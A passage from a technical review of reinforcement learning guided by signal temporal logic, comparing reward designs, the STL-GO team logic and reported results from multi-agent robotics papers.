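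Their own method does not use a model. They argue that STL is hard to learn from mainly because a formula does not specify exactly when to reach each goal. For example, "Eventually reach A and eventually reach B, both within 160 steps" does not specify which comes first. Once someone chooses the times, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, the task becomes a sequence of ordinary goals, and the agent can receive a reward for progress towards each one.

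TGPO first breaks the formula into tasks that require being somewhere at a particular moment and tasks that require keeping a condition true over an interval. The example from the start of this section becomes "be at A at step t₁" and "be at B at step t₁ + t₂", with t₁ between 0 and 60 and t₂ between 0 and 10. A policy then trains on many choices of these times, which it receives as inputs. Its state also includes a clock, a count of finished subgoals, a marker for a half-finished one and a flag for each safety constraint.

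The reward at each step is a weighted sum of four terms: closeness to the current subgoal, a bonus for completing a subgoal, a larger bonus for completing all of them without breaking a constraint, and a penalty for breaking a constraint. The robustness of the whole trace affects the reward only at the last step.

Some choices of times, or schedules, are impossible to carry out, and trying them at random would waste most of the training. The learning algorithm already trains a critic, a second network that predicts the return. TGPO uses the critic to rate schedules, and picks most of those it trains on with a random walk that favours high ratings. To avoid getting stuck on an early mistake by the critic, it also draws some schedules at random and reuses those that have produced the highest robustness. After training, the agent samples several schedules and carries out the one the critic rates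 highest.

Meng and colleagues describe TGPO as a method for general STL tasks, but this version doesn't support "or" or any formula that puts "eventually" inside "always". They say extra variables could represent both cases. As it stands, this version can't handle the patrol formula in the last example, although flags can.

The four weights also bring back some of the hand-tuning that STL rewards were meant to remove, and the bonuses do not match the formula exactly. An agent that visits A at step 30 instead of step 35 misses the bonus even though it may satisfy the formula. More worryingly, an agent can earn a bonus while violating the formula. For a subgoal such as "stay at A from step 35 to step 45", the half-finished marker only checks the agent's position at steps 35 and 45. An agent that left in between and came back would still get the bonus, though it would lose some reward for closeness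 and get negative robustness at the end. This follows from the definitions and is not an observed failure.

### Following a tube

Jagabathula and colleagues decide even more in advance. A spatiotemporal tube is a region that moves and changes size over time, and any trace that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For "visit A, then B", the tube might lead from the start to A by step 30, narrow until it fits inside A, and lead on to B by step 38. The agent only has to keep up with it. For a round tube, the reward at time t is

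k × (radius of the tube at t − distance from its centre at t)

where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre and negative outside. The agent needs no history, only its current state and a clock.

Earlier funnel-based rewards also used limits that tighten over time, but applied them to the robustness value instead of the robot's state. According to Jagabathula and colleagues, those rewards can enforce only a fragment of STL, whereas tubes cover the full logic. This claim depends on having a valid tube, which has to be built separately before training, and Jagabathula and colleagues use earlier methods to build it. A tube also settles choices that the formula leaves open, so a run can leave the tube and still satisfy the formula.

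A robot that stays inside the tube at every step is guaranteed to satisfy the specification, but it can also earn a high return without staying inside. For box-shaped tubes, the paper defines a reward that adds up the weighted margins in each direction. Suppose the box is 2 metres wide and 10 metres long, and both directions have a weight of 1. A robot that is centred lengthwise but 1 metre beyond the side scores 5 − 1 = 4. This is two thirds of the maximum of 6, although the paper says that the reward penalises any state outside the tube.

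Because the clock is the only memory, the tube moves on towards B even if a gust makes the drone miss A. The drone can then catch up and collect positive rewards for the rest of the run, although it has already failed the task. Jagabathula and colleagues applied the method to a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, and the reward allows this in all three.

### What the experiments measured

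These papers measure success in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh gave no satisfaction rate for either the cart-pole or the quadrotor. For the quadrotor, they compared the rescaled rewards of two agents that had different reward functions.

Li and colleagues compared policies by average robustness in simulation, over four random starts. A carefully tuned hand-written reward did about as well as their robustness reward when the arm had one goal, but much worse when it had three. They counted successes on the Baxter robot, where the policy trained on robustness placed the toast in 10 out of 10 attempts and the one trained on a hand-written reward did not learn the task.

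Over 500 test runs, Venkataraman and colleagues' patrolling agent met the formula 68% of the time when it had 2 steps between visits, 82% with 4 and 84% with 5. Some of the failures may have been unavoidable, because the agent moved in the intended direction only 93% of the time, and Venkataraman and colleagues do not report what rate a perfect policy would reach. Meng and colleagues also measured success rate, in five simulated settings ranging from a point moving on a plane to a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. Their method, TGPO, improved on the best competing method by 31.6% on average, with the largest gains on long tasks and complex robots.

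The two window papers measured both robustness and satisfaction, and compared the two training rewards over the same number of runs. In a patrol task on 16 cells, Aksaray and colleagues found that the policy trained on satisfaction met the formula in 73% of runs, against 94% for the policy trained on robustness. In a similar task, Jones and colleagues got 0% for satisfaction and 100% for robustness. Both papers explain that an agent that almost completes the patrol gets no more satisfaction reward than one that never tries, but it gets a higher robustness score, which the algorithm can use to detect progress. Jones and colleagues add that with unlimited training, the policy trained on satisfaction would meet the formula at least as often as the other, so the advantage they measured is in learning speed.

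## How are requirements on a whole team written down?

The training methods in the last section each use a formula about one agent. The simplest way to extend them to a team is to give every agent its own formula, such as "drone 1 always stays above the north valley". The designer can then train each drone separately. But some requirements are about how the drones relate to one another. Suppose the wildfire team must ensure that "every drone is always seen by at least two others", so that a crash never goes unnoticed. A formula about drone 1's own position, speed and battery cannot refer to the drones that see it. The designer could keep the drones in view of one another by confining each to a small patch of sky near the others, but the team could not then search the forest.

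The other simple choice is one STL formula over the joint state. Its predicates can compare drones, for example "80 − (distance between drones 1 and 2) ≥ 0". But STL has no operator for "at least two", so the formula has to list every pair of possible watchers. For drone 1 in a team of four, that part of the formula is "2 and 3 see it, or 2 and 4 see it, or 3 and 4 see it". The formula lists 12 pairs for the whole team, 360 for a team of ten, and 58,800 for a team of fifty. The designer also has to rewrite it whenever a drone joins or drops out.

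A predicate can be any function of the state, so the designer could do the counting inside one, for instance with a function that returns the second-best view anyone has of drone 1. This works for facts about a single moment, but not for "at least two neighbours that will return to base within five minutes", because a predicate depends only on the current state.

### Counting neighbours on a graph

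Zhao and colleagues designed STL-GO (Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators) to state requirements on a whole team directly. Each agent is a node, and each kind of relation has its own graph. For example, an arrow in the sensing graph might mean that one drone sees another, while an arrow in the communication graph might mean that one drone can send messages to another. Each arrow can have a weight, such as a distance or a signal strength, and the graphs can change over time.

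The logic keeps the usual STL operators and adds two, "incoming" and "outgoing". For each, the designer chooses a set of graphs, a range for the weights, a range for the count, and an inner formula φ. An agent satisfies "incoming" if the number of arrows pointing to it is within the count range. An arrow is counted only if its weight is within the weight range and the agent at its other end satisfies φ. "Outgoing" does the same for arrows that leave the agent. If there are several graphs, a further setting determines whether the count must be within range in at least one of them or in all of them.

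Counts from different graphs are not added together, so a drone with one neighbour in the sensing graph and a different one in the communication graph has only one neighbour in each. The operators count arrows rather than agents. Zhao and colleagues allow several arrows between the same pair of agents, so two radio links to one neighbour count as two.

A formula built this way is agent-local, meaning it is true or false of a particular agent at a particular time. Multi-agent formulas form a second layer. They can apply an agent-local formula to a named agent, to all agents or to at least one agent, and they can also contain predicates over the joint state. The order of the operators can matter. "Eventually, all drones are at base" requires all the drones to be there at the same moment, while "for all drones, eventually at base" allows them to be there at different times.

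If arrows in the sensing graph run from the drone that sees to the drone it sees, the drone requirement becomes

always ( for all agents: incoming[sensing graph, count ≥ 2] true )

The inner formula is "true" because any watcher counts. A stricter version replaces it with "battery ≥ 20%", so a watcher counts only if it has enough charge. The table shows the values of both versions at one moment for a team in which only drone 4 is low on battery.

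| Drone | Drones it sees | Its watchers | Number of watchers | Watchers with enough charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The team violates the requirement because only drone 3 sees drone 4. If drone 2 turned its camera from drone 1 to drone 4, every drone would have two watchers. The team would still violate the stricter version, because one of drone 2's two watchers is drone 4.

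Every drone in the table sees two others, so replacing "incoming" with "outgoing" would make the formula true. The two are easy to confuse because researchers draw the arrows in both directions. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrow as carrying information to the agent it points at, so a sensing arrow would run from the drone being seen to the drone that sees it. In a later paper, several of the same researchers draw sensing arrows from the drone that sees to the drone being seen, as here.

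### Checking a formula with partial information

A program with a full record of all states and graphs can check an STL-GO formula by working outwards from its innermost parts. A single drone usually has only part of that record, so Zhao and colleagues give each agent its own monitor, which evaluates agent-local formulas as true, false or "undetermined". The monitor has access to all the graphs but only some of the other agents' states.

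To evaluate "incoming" or "outgoing", the monitor counts how many neighbours definitely satisfy the inner formula and how many might, including those with unknown states. For "at least two", the answer is true if the first count is 2 or more, false if the second is below 2, and undetermined otherwise. Suppose drone 1 is checking whether it has two watchers with enough charge, and has received only drone 2's battery level, which is high enough. One watcher definitely qualifies and three might, so the answer is undetermined. If drone 3's battery level then arrives and is also high enough, the answer becomes true, whatever the state of drone 4. Drone 4 itself has only one watcher, so its monitor can return false without any battery readings.

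The monitor's definite answers are correct, but it may seldom give one. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a month of data from the bike-sharing system in Jersey City, treating its 118 stations as agents. One formula, meant to stop bikes from clustering, required that whenever more than 15 bikes arrived at a busy station within an hour, at most four nearby stations could have a net gain of more than five. With full information, the formula held on 12 of the 31 days and was violated on the other 19. The station's own monitor confirmed the 12 days but returned "undetermined" for all 19 violations. On another formula, about whether users could find a bike nearby, it reached a verdict on 30 of the 31 days.

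The assumption that every agent knows all the graphs is also hard to meet with drones. Zhao and colleagues consider it reasonable when the network is fixed or changes slowly, but a drone's sensing graph changes whenever any drone turns. The monitors work on recorded traces, so they cannot yet give live warnings.

### From a verdict to a score

A reward must be a number, but the 2025 paper defined only when an STL-GO formula is true or false. In June 2026, Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues gave a method for constructing a numerical robustness for STL-GO in *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators*. They note that nobody had defined one for the logic before.

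If a designer writes the requirement as a long STL formula and scores it with the usual minimum and maximum, the drone team's score is the margin of the worst-off drone's second-best watcher. A drone with four good watchers scores no better than one with two, although it could lose two and still meet the requirement. If nine agents have a robustness of 10 and the tenth has −0.01, the team's score is −0.01. The masking problem therefore occurs across agents as well as over time.

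Paul and colleagues keep the ordinary rules for "and", "not" and "until" but score the graph operators in three steps. They list the neighbours whose arrows qualify, combine those neighbours' scores into a summary, and turn the summary into a single number. The summary might be a count, or the highest score with a list of the agents that contributed to it. They tried four versions of this scoring: true-or-false, minimum and maximum, a score based on how far the count falls short, and a hybrid.

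The choice of rule matters a great deal for the drone requirement. Its inner formula is "true", which has no margin, so a rule that uses only the neighbours' margins gives plus infinity for two watchers and minus infinity for one, which shows only whether the requirement is met. A rule based on the count, the number of watchers minus 2, would give the four drones in the table 1, 0, 0 and −1. The team's score would be the lowest of these, −1, and losing drone 4's last watcher would lower it to −2.

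Even then, the score changes in jumps. Paul and colleagues object that existing scores treat a neighbour just out of range the same as one far away. This is true of scores computed from a graph, where an arrow either exists or doesn't, but not of the long STL formula, whose distance predicates change in value with every metre. Their own method also starts from a list of qualifying arrows, so a drone flying towards a distant teammate gets no credit for the approach until it comes into range.

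The score provably has the right sign if the rule for combining neighbours' scores gives zero or more exactly when the number of satisfying neighbours is in range. Some natural-looking rules don't meet this condition. One example is a hybrid that adds a bonus for each participating neighbour to the highest neighbour's score. In a constructed case, a drone needs two watchers with enough charge but has only one, whose battery is 5 percentage points above the minimum. With a bonus of 1 per neighbour, the score is 5 + 1 = 6, although the drone violates the formula. A designer who used this rule as a reward would lose the guarantee that the score has the right sign.

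If a requirement sets an upper limit on the count, a score with the right sign will sometimes fall when a neighbour improves. Suppose an agent may have at most four neighbours that satisfy φ. If a fifth improves enough to satisfy φ, the requirement is broken and the score must fall. Such a score can't also have the property of never falling when a neighbour improves, which Paul and colleagues prove under separate conditions.

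The time to compute a score grows in proportion to the formula's length, the number of agents, the number of time steps, the number of graphs and the largest number of neighbours. This makes the score much more practical as a reward than one computed from a formula with 58,800 pairs. The experiments used up to 100 vehicles on a two-dimensional plane and a network of satellites and ground stations. These agents moved at random, so the experiments tested the scoring but not whether an agent could learn from it.

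### Planning without learning

A month later, much the same group published *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to plan a team's movements from an STL-GO formula. The method translates the formula, the agents' motion and the graphs into constraints for a general-purpose solver. The paper compares Z3, which searches for any plan that satisfies the constraints, with Gurobi, which can also minimise a quantity such as the distance flown.

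The test was a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Fast "locator" drones patrol known assembly areas to find out which ones have an emergency, then assign slower "rescuer" drones, which must carry people to a rescue centre before a deadline. The plan branches according to what the locators find. With nine locators, three rescuers and all three graphs (sensing, communication and task assignment), Z3 took 16.5 seconds in total for eight combinations of emergencies. Gurobi took 1,480 seconds when it had nothing to minimise, and reached its time limit for every team size when it had to minimise distance. For the same team without any graph operators, Z3 took 1.7 seconds and Gurobi took 277.

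Any plan the solver returns is guaranteed to satisfy the formula, but only if the drones move exactly as the model predicts. The model is linear and has no randomness. One central planner decides everything in advance, so if a gust blows a drone off course, the drone has no rule for getting back.

The guarantee also covers only what the formula requires. One of the mission's rules is meant to ensure that the team passes on news of an emergency in time. As written, the rule holds if any locator has a radio link to another drone before the deadline, even if neither drone knows about the emergency. Paul and colleagues do not report a plan that satisfied the rule without passing on the news.

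No published work appears to train policies on STL-GO rewards. The July 2026 planning paper lists learning policies that satisfy STL-GO formulas as an open direction, although this was a goal of the NSF-funded project behind the paper.

### Other ways to describe a team

STL-GO can make some requirements much shorter. The planning paper compares it with HyperLTL, a logic that relates several traces to one another, on a 10 by 10 grid where a firefighter and a medic must stay within radio range. With Z3, the STL-GO version needed about 2,400 constraints and the HyperLTL version about 355,000. With Gurobi, the STL-GO version was slightly larger than the HyperLTL version but took less than half the time to solve.

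Capability temporal logic (CaTL) and its extension CaTL+ are for teams whose members have different skills. A typical requirement is "within ten minutes, at least two drones with infrared cameras inspect the valley". The formula doesn't name the drones, so the planner decides which ones to send. Paul and colleagues note that CaTL focuses on skills and tasks, while STL-GO describes who can see, reach or talk to whom.

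Team Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (t-STREL, 2025) shares its name with an earlier logic, STREL, which Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) present in *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*. STREL can express requirements on routes through a network. For example, "reach" could require that a drone at the fire has a radio route of at most three hops to the base station, passing only through drones with enough charge. "Escape" requires a route through suitable agents that ends far enough from its start, measured by the shortest path between those two points rather than the length of the route.

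STREL cannot count neighbours or combine several graphs. STL-GO can express both of STREL's operators, but in general only by listing every eligible route, which brings back the long formulas that its counting operators avoid. STREL also had a numerical robustness years before STL-GO did. In *Neural Network-based Control for Multi-Agent Systems from Spatio-Temporal Specifications* (2021), Alsalehi, Mehdipour and colleagues had already used STREL to specify what neural-network controllers for a team should do.

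## How are teams trained on temporal-logic rewards, and how well does it work?

Most experiments on training teams don't use a team logic. They give each agent an ordinary formula of its own, whose predicates may refer to the other agents. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Guided by Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), Wang, Yang and colleagues did this with STL for simulated cars in a traffic jam. (They are a different group from the Wang, Li and colleagues who worked on temporal robustness.)

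### Four requirements for a traffic jam

The jam takes place in CARLA, a driving simulator. Broken-down cars block three lanes, and three autonomous cars must get through the only open lane. In the formulas below, pᵢ and vᵢ are the position and speed of car i, a is its acceleration limit, and T is the number of time steps in a run. A car is "near the gap" if it is within a set distance of the narrow part of the road.

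| Requirement for car i | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from every other car j | always[0,T−1] ( ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − (vⱼ − vᵢ)²/(2a) ≥ ε₁ ) |
| Reach the destination | eventually[0,T−1] ( ‖pᵢ − destination‖ ≤ ε₂ ) |
| Stop before the gap | always[0,T−1] ( not (near the gap) or eventually[0,τ] (vᵢ ≤ 0) ) |
| Do not wait there too long | always[0,T−1] ( not (near the gap) or waiting time < T_max ) |

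The squared term in the distance formula is the extra room a car needs to match the other car's speed. Squaring removes the sign of the speed difference, so the formula requires the same extra room even when the car ahead is pulling away. With a = 5 m/s² and a speed difference of 10 m/s, that is 10 metres. The last two formulas have the form "if near the gap, then ...", so a car that never approaches the gap satisfies both, although it would presumably miss its destination.

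### From formula to reward

At each time step, every car chooses whether to keep going, change to the left or right lane, brake, or use one of several throttle settings. It bases the choice on its own position, speed, acceleration and heading, the same data from the other cars, and its destination. If necessary, a shield then replaces the action with the closest control input that satisfies a control barrier function for the distances to the cars in front and behind, which is meant to guarantee that the cars don't collide.

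The cars carry out the resulting actions, and the program adds the new joint state to a record that holds at most the last L steps. Each car's reward is the robustness of its own formula on this record. Wang and colleagues, like Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, score short stretches of a run to make credit assignment easier.

The learning algorithm, an actor-critic method, trains a policy (the actor) and a critic for each car. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the update makes the actor more likely to choose it again, but limits how much the policy can change at once. Training is centralised, but each actor chooses actions using only its own observations, which in the jam include the data that the other cars share. The actor and critic are both recurrent networks, so they carry some memory from one step to the next, which could partly make up for the short record.

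In the experiments, the reward was not the robustness of the four requirements joined by "and". It was a weighted sum plus a constant:

reward = c₁ρ₁ + c₂ρ₂ + c₃ρ₃ + c₄ρ₄ + b

Here ρ₁ to ρ₄ are the robustness values of the four requirements. The sum avoids masking, but like a hand-written reward it needs weights, and a gain on one requirement can offset a loss on another. Suppose all the weights are 1 and b is 0. A car with robustness values of −1, 2, 2 and 2 gets a reward of 5 despite violating the distance requirement, while a car with values of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 satisfies all four requirements and gets 3.5. The constant b makes no difference if all runs have the same length, but a positive b favours longer runs if a run can end early.

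### What Wang and colleagues measured

The simpler tests used a "particle world", a flat space where agents move up, down, left or right or stay put. The agents had to cover one set of landmarks, then a second set, without colliding. In one task each agent had its own landmarks, and in the other the agents had to work out who should go where. Training lasted 30,000 episodes (practice runs) of 25 steps each.

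| Task | Mean return, STL reward | Mean return, hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned landmarks | −162.0 ± 29.9 | −169.2 ± 33.6 |
| Unassigned landmarks | −120.5 ± 18.1 | −128.4 ± 17.9 |

The gaps of 7 and 8 points are small compared with the spread. An illustration of the first task shows a clearer difference. The agents trained on the hand-written reward hover around the first landmarks, while those trained on the STL reward go on to the second set. Wang and colleagues do not report how often each team completed both stages.

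The formulas also leave out one of the paper's own requirements, that the agents visit the first set before the second. A team that visited the second set, then the first, then the second again would satisfy every formula. The short record causes another mismatch. Once an agent has been away from the first landmarks for more than L steps, the record no longer contains the visit, so the value of "eventually visit the first landmarks" turns negative again. This follows from the definitions, but the paper doesn't give the value of L or report whether the mismatch affected training.

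The results in the traffic jam look much stronger. Wang and colleagues also tested a larger version with three more autonomous cars. MAPPO and MAA2C, two standard multi-agent learning algorithms, used a hand-written reward for speed, progress and avoiding collisions.

| Training method | Collision-free episodes, three cars | Collision-free episodes, six cars | Total return, six cars |
|---|---|---|---|
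| STL reward, with shield | 97% | 90% | 31,828 ± 2,772 |
| MAPPO, with shield | 74% | 64% | 27,617 ± 9,504 |
| MAA2C, with shield | 88% | 68% | 24,169 ± 4,134 |
| MAPPO, without shield | 65% | 20% | 21,410 ± 2,849 |

The shield and the reward both seem to help. With MAPPO, adding the shield raised the collision-free rate from 65% to 74% with three cars and from 20% to 64% with six. Replacing MAPPO's hand-written reward with the STL reward added another 23 percentage points with three cars and 26 with six. Some of that gain could come from other differences between the learning algorithms, since just switching from MAPPO to MAA2C added 14 points with three cars. The STL reward wasn't tested without the shield, so the table doesn't show how safely the cars would drive with that reward alone.

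Training lasted only 100 episodes of 150 steps, and Wang and colleagues label these figures as training results, so the figures describe cars that were still learning. A collision-free episode meets only one of the four requirements, and the cars could avoid collisions without getting through the gap in time. The returns cover all four requirements, but every method's return is calculated with the STL reward, which favours the only method trained on it. The paper doesn't report how often the cars met all four requirements.

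### Training against opponents

The cars in the jam compete for one lane, but no car is rewarded for another's failure. *Enforcing Signal Temporal Logic Specifications in Multi-Agent Adversarial Environments* (2018) deals with opponents that are. Defensive agents maximise an objective that enforces an STL formula, and adversarial agents minimise it. The learning method extends minimax Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a, o) for each state s, own action a and opponent's action o. The value of a state is the best average the defenders can secure against the opponent's worst reply:

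V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a. Suppose a guard robot must cover one of two gates, and an intruder picks a gate at the same moment. The robustness is 2 if they pick the same gate and −3 if they don't. A guard that always covers the north gate gets −3 against an intruder that goes south. A guard that picks each gate with probability 0.5 averages −0.5 whatever the intruder does, and no other policy has a better worst-case average.

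This caution gives up reward against weaker opponents. If the intruder goes north 80% of the time, the random guard still averages −0.5, but a guard that always covers the north gate averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.

When each side plays its best worst-case strategy in such a game, the result is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) applies Nash equilibrium to players with goals in linear temporal logic. Each player prefers any run that meets its goal to any run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. Such an equilibrium can be useless to a team. Suppose two drones each have the goal of meeting at a distant site. If both stay at base, neither can meet its goal by flying there alone, so staying at base is an equilibrium. A strong Nash equilibrium rules this out by also requiring that no group of players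 can do better by changing strategies together.

The STLGame framework searches for equilibria when the task is an STL formula. A classic search method is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly computes its best response to the others' average behavior so far. According to the review in *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), this converges to a Nash equilibrium when two players have exactly opposed interests, as the guard and the intruder do, and in some other special classes of game. Convergence is not guaranteed in general when interests are only partly opposed, as in the traffic jam, where each car has its own formula.

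### Responding to different opponents

Equilibrium methods prepare an agent for rational opponents. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) instead trains agents to adapt to varied opponents, some of which play badly. It specifies the task in strategy logic, which can state "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". The goal these phrases apply to is written in linear temporal logic, so SLICR can't express STL's time limits, but it computes rewards with minimum and maximum rules similar to STL's.

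The order of the two phrases matters. In their example, a ship must cross a 3 by 3 grid without meeting a pirate, and can go around on the left or the right. "There is a ship strategy that works against every pirate strategy" is false, because the pirate can wait on whichever route the ship uses. "For every pirate strategy, there is a ship strategy that works" only requires the ship to have a good reply to each one. In a version with four pirate strategies, a ship with good replies to three of them succeeds 75% of the time, and correcting the fourth reply raises this to 100%.

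To make such replies possible, a network compresses each agent's history into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that these numbers help predict what the opponents observe, what they do now and what they will do over the next few steps. The learning algorithm has access to information about the opponents during training, but afterwards the agent has only its own observations.

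The theoretical guarantee requires a summary of an agent's history that loses no information about the opponents' strategies. Rafieioskouei and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to achieve when agents see only part of the state. In the ship example, the ship and the pirate each observe only their own position. Until they meet, the ship's history contains no information about the pirate's route, so the ship could not use any summary of that history to decide which way to go.

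At each step in their method, the agent's reward is the robustness of the whole trace so far, and training maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. The proof that this leads to the highest satisfaction probability also assumes that the sum ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the specification. Sums of robustness-based rewards don't always do this, as the two-region example for Aksaray and colleagues' reward showed.

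The tests covered a predator-prey game, football and small battles in StarCraft, a strategy game, with ten training runs for each. The opponents were trained with several other learning algorithms. In the football task, one player had to score against a goalkeeper while five opponents chased. SLICR scored 47 goals in 100 episodes against opponents it had faced in training, about 30 more than LIAM, an earlier method for modelling opponents. Against new opponents it scored 37, about 20 more than LIAM. The largest gap was in a StarCraft battle with three units on each side, where SLICR won about 90% of the time against new opponents and LIAM rarely won.

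Goals and wins are useful measures because they are separate from the reward, but comparing SLICR with LIAM on them does not isolate the effect of the logic, since the two differ in several ways. A more direct test replaced the logic reward in SLICR with a hand-shaped one. In the three-unit battle, both versions eventually won almost every time against familiar opponents, but the version with the logic reward kept an advantage of up to 35 percentage points against new ones.

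SLICR also includes a component that detects opponents that act at random and removes the episodes involving them from the training data. Rafieioskouei and colleagues call this component a shield, although it doesn't block unsafe actions.

### Getting a team to agree

Some of the same researchers had earlier used logic for cooperation. *HypRL* (2025), by Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, trains policies on formulas in HyperLTL, a logic that relates several traces to one another. A formula might require that for every route the firefighter takes, there is a route for the medic that stays within radio range. HypRL replaces "there is a route" with a function that produces the medic's route from the firefighter's (Skolemisation). Learning then means finding that function, with robustness as the reward. The tests included safety-constrained planning and Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem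 with competing goals.

A formula with "or" creates a different problem for a team. Suppose all the drones must gather at site P or all must gather at site Q. If one drone heads for P and the others for Q, the team fails even though every drone is pursuing a valid option. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) handles this with a task monitor, a finite-state device that records which parts of a task are complete. The method uses its own specification language instead of STL, with separate predicates for individual goals and team-wide goals.

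Each agent has its own copy of the monitor. One central monitor for individual goals would need a state for every combination of the agents' progress, so eight agents with five stages each could require 5⁸ = 390,625 states. Separate monitors need about 8 × 5 = 40 states in total. Where the agents must agree on a branch, each waits for the others to arrive, and a majority vote then decides which branch they all take. Even after training, the agents need information about the whole team to check team goals.

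The reward gives partial credit for progress through the monitor. Among unfinished runs, one that reaches a later stage never scores less than one that stops earlier, so an agent can't make up for a missing stage by doing very well on earlier ones. The weighted sum in the traffic jam doesn't prevent this.

With three agents moving in two dimensions, the teams satisfied each of four specifications 97.3% to 99.6% of the time. A central controller did about as well on three and reached 90.8% on the fourth, which had the most individual goals. When agents could not see their monitor's state, they scored 0% on three of the four and 72% on the other. In the hardest test, eight StarCraft units had to retreat from the enemy and then return to shooting range, three times in a row. Agents trained with Eappen and Jagannathan's method managed this 86.8% of the time, while both alternatives scored 0%.

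Larger teams train in small groups before training as a full team. Ten agents start as five pairs, then form two groups of at least four, and finally train as one team. This works only if a smaller group can do the task. For example, no smaller group can practise collecting a load that fills all ten robots to capacity.

### One network for the whole team

Another way to avoid disagreement is to let a single network choose every agent's action. *Multi-agent transformer-accelerated RL for satisfaction of STL specifications* (Larsson Forsberg, Nikou and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents with separate policies may fail if one unexpectedly changes its behaviour, whereas a central network can adapt.

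The obstacle is the size of the input. Each of their three agents observed 18 numbers per step, so a full run of 25 steps produced 3 × 18 × 25 = 1,350 numbers. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It processes all the observations so far in parallel, each labeled with its agent and time step. The network learns which past observations matter for the next action, then chooses the agents' actions one after another, so each choice can take the earlier ones into account.

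The reward is the robustness of the trace so far. In the first task, each agent had to visit two landmarks within 25 steps. In the second, all three agents had to meet at one landmark, and each also had to visit a landmark of its own. Larsson Forsberg and colleagues trained each method five times and tested every policy on 2,560 runs. The table gives the lowest and highest satisfaction rates among each method's five policies.

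| Method | Two landmarks each | Meeting and own landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 52.5–68.8% | 32.9–51.9% |
| Q-learning on the full history | 36.0–38.8% | 21.4–23.2% |
| Recurrent network | 7.5–20.0% | 17.7–37.0% |

The transformer did best on both tasks, but even after 400,000 training episodes, its best policy failed the second one almost half the time. A team succeeds only if every agent does, so the team success rates are lower than those of individual agents. If the three agents in the first task succeeded independently, a team rate of 68.8% would mean that each agent succeeded about 88% of the time.

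The conditions were also easy, because Larsson Forsberg and colleagues switched off collisions and used only "eventually" and "and" in both formulas. With such formulas, the robustness of the trace so far can never fall, because a later mistake can't undo a visit. They did not cover safety requirements or tasks where an agent must reach a place and stay there, which they left to future work. Central control also needs every agent to send its observations and wait for a reply, so communication delays limit how fast the team can act.

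### Larger teams

*Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of up to 32 agents, the largest in this group of studies, but it doesn't use reinforcement learning. It uses a known model of how the agents move to calculate directly how each change in the planner's parameters would affect robustness, instead of discovering this by trial and error.

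The planner's graph neural network takes the agents' starting positions as a graph, passes information between neighbours, and gives each agent a first waypoint. A smaller network then produces the remaining waypoints one by one. A separate learned controller steers each agent to its waypoints and avoids collisions. Training maximises the robustness of the planned waypoints and penalises the distance between the plan and the path the agents actually follow. Without the penalty, the planner could score well with waypoints that no agent can reach in time.

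The main test used simulated cars with limited turning. Eappen and colleagues compared their graph-network planner with a mixed-integer solver that plans for each agent separately, and gave both the same collision-avoidance controller. Each cell below lists the planner's success rate first, then the solver's.

| Task | 8 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the goals in one of two rooms | 100% / 85% | 100% / 53% | 88% / 18% |
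| Cover several places in any order | 100% / 95% | 96% / 76% | 84% / 54% |
| Patrol repeatedly | 100% / 80% | 98% / 66% | 86% / 39% |
| Visit places in a fixed order | 95% / 98% | 86% / 85% | 67% / 59% |

The solver's agents usually completed the formula, but they collided more often than the graph-network planner's. In the two-room task with 32 agents, 96% of the solver's agents finished, but only 20% avoided a collision. The graph-network planner took less than a tenth of a second, while the solver took 3 to 112 seconds. But the planner's agents took longer routes, and the successful ones needed about 1.3 to 2.5 times as long to finish.

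Eappen and colleagues report an average 65% improvement in success rate. That figure matches the average relative gain across the twelve comparisons, and about half of it comes from the two-room task with 32 agents, where success rose from 18% to 88%. In absolute terms, the average gain is about 24 percentage points.

The success rates also appear to count individual agents, not whole teams. Eappen and colleagues report 30 starting conditions per experiment, so a whole-team rate would have to be a multiple of 1/30 (about 3.3%), and figures such as 96.25% are not. If the rates do count individual agents, a rate of 88% with 32 agents means that about four agents fail in an average run. That rate isn't comparable with the transformer's 68.8%, which counts only runs where all three agents succeed.

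The graph network gives agents information about one another, and whether it helped depended on the task. When agents had to visit places in a fixed order, removing it cut the success rate from 95% to 70% with 8 agents and from 67% to 48% with 32. When 32 agents had to cover places in any order, removing it raised the success rate slightly, from 84% to 91%.

Eappen and colleagues also flew five real drones in two dimensions. Every agent in their experiments had the same formula and could satisfy it alone as long as it avoided the others. They note that the method would not easily handle formulas over the joint state, which might require agents to synchronise their goals.

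## Does a higher robustness reward mean the requirement is met more often?

If a formula states exactly what the designer wants, the designer mainly cares about the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run satisfies the formula. Training usually maximises something else, such as the average robustness, or a sum of robustness scores over several requirements or several stretches of a run. Any of these can go up while the satisfaction probability goes down.

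### Large margins can pay for failures

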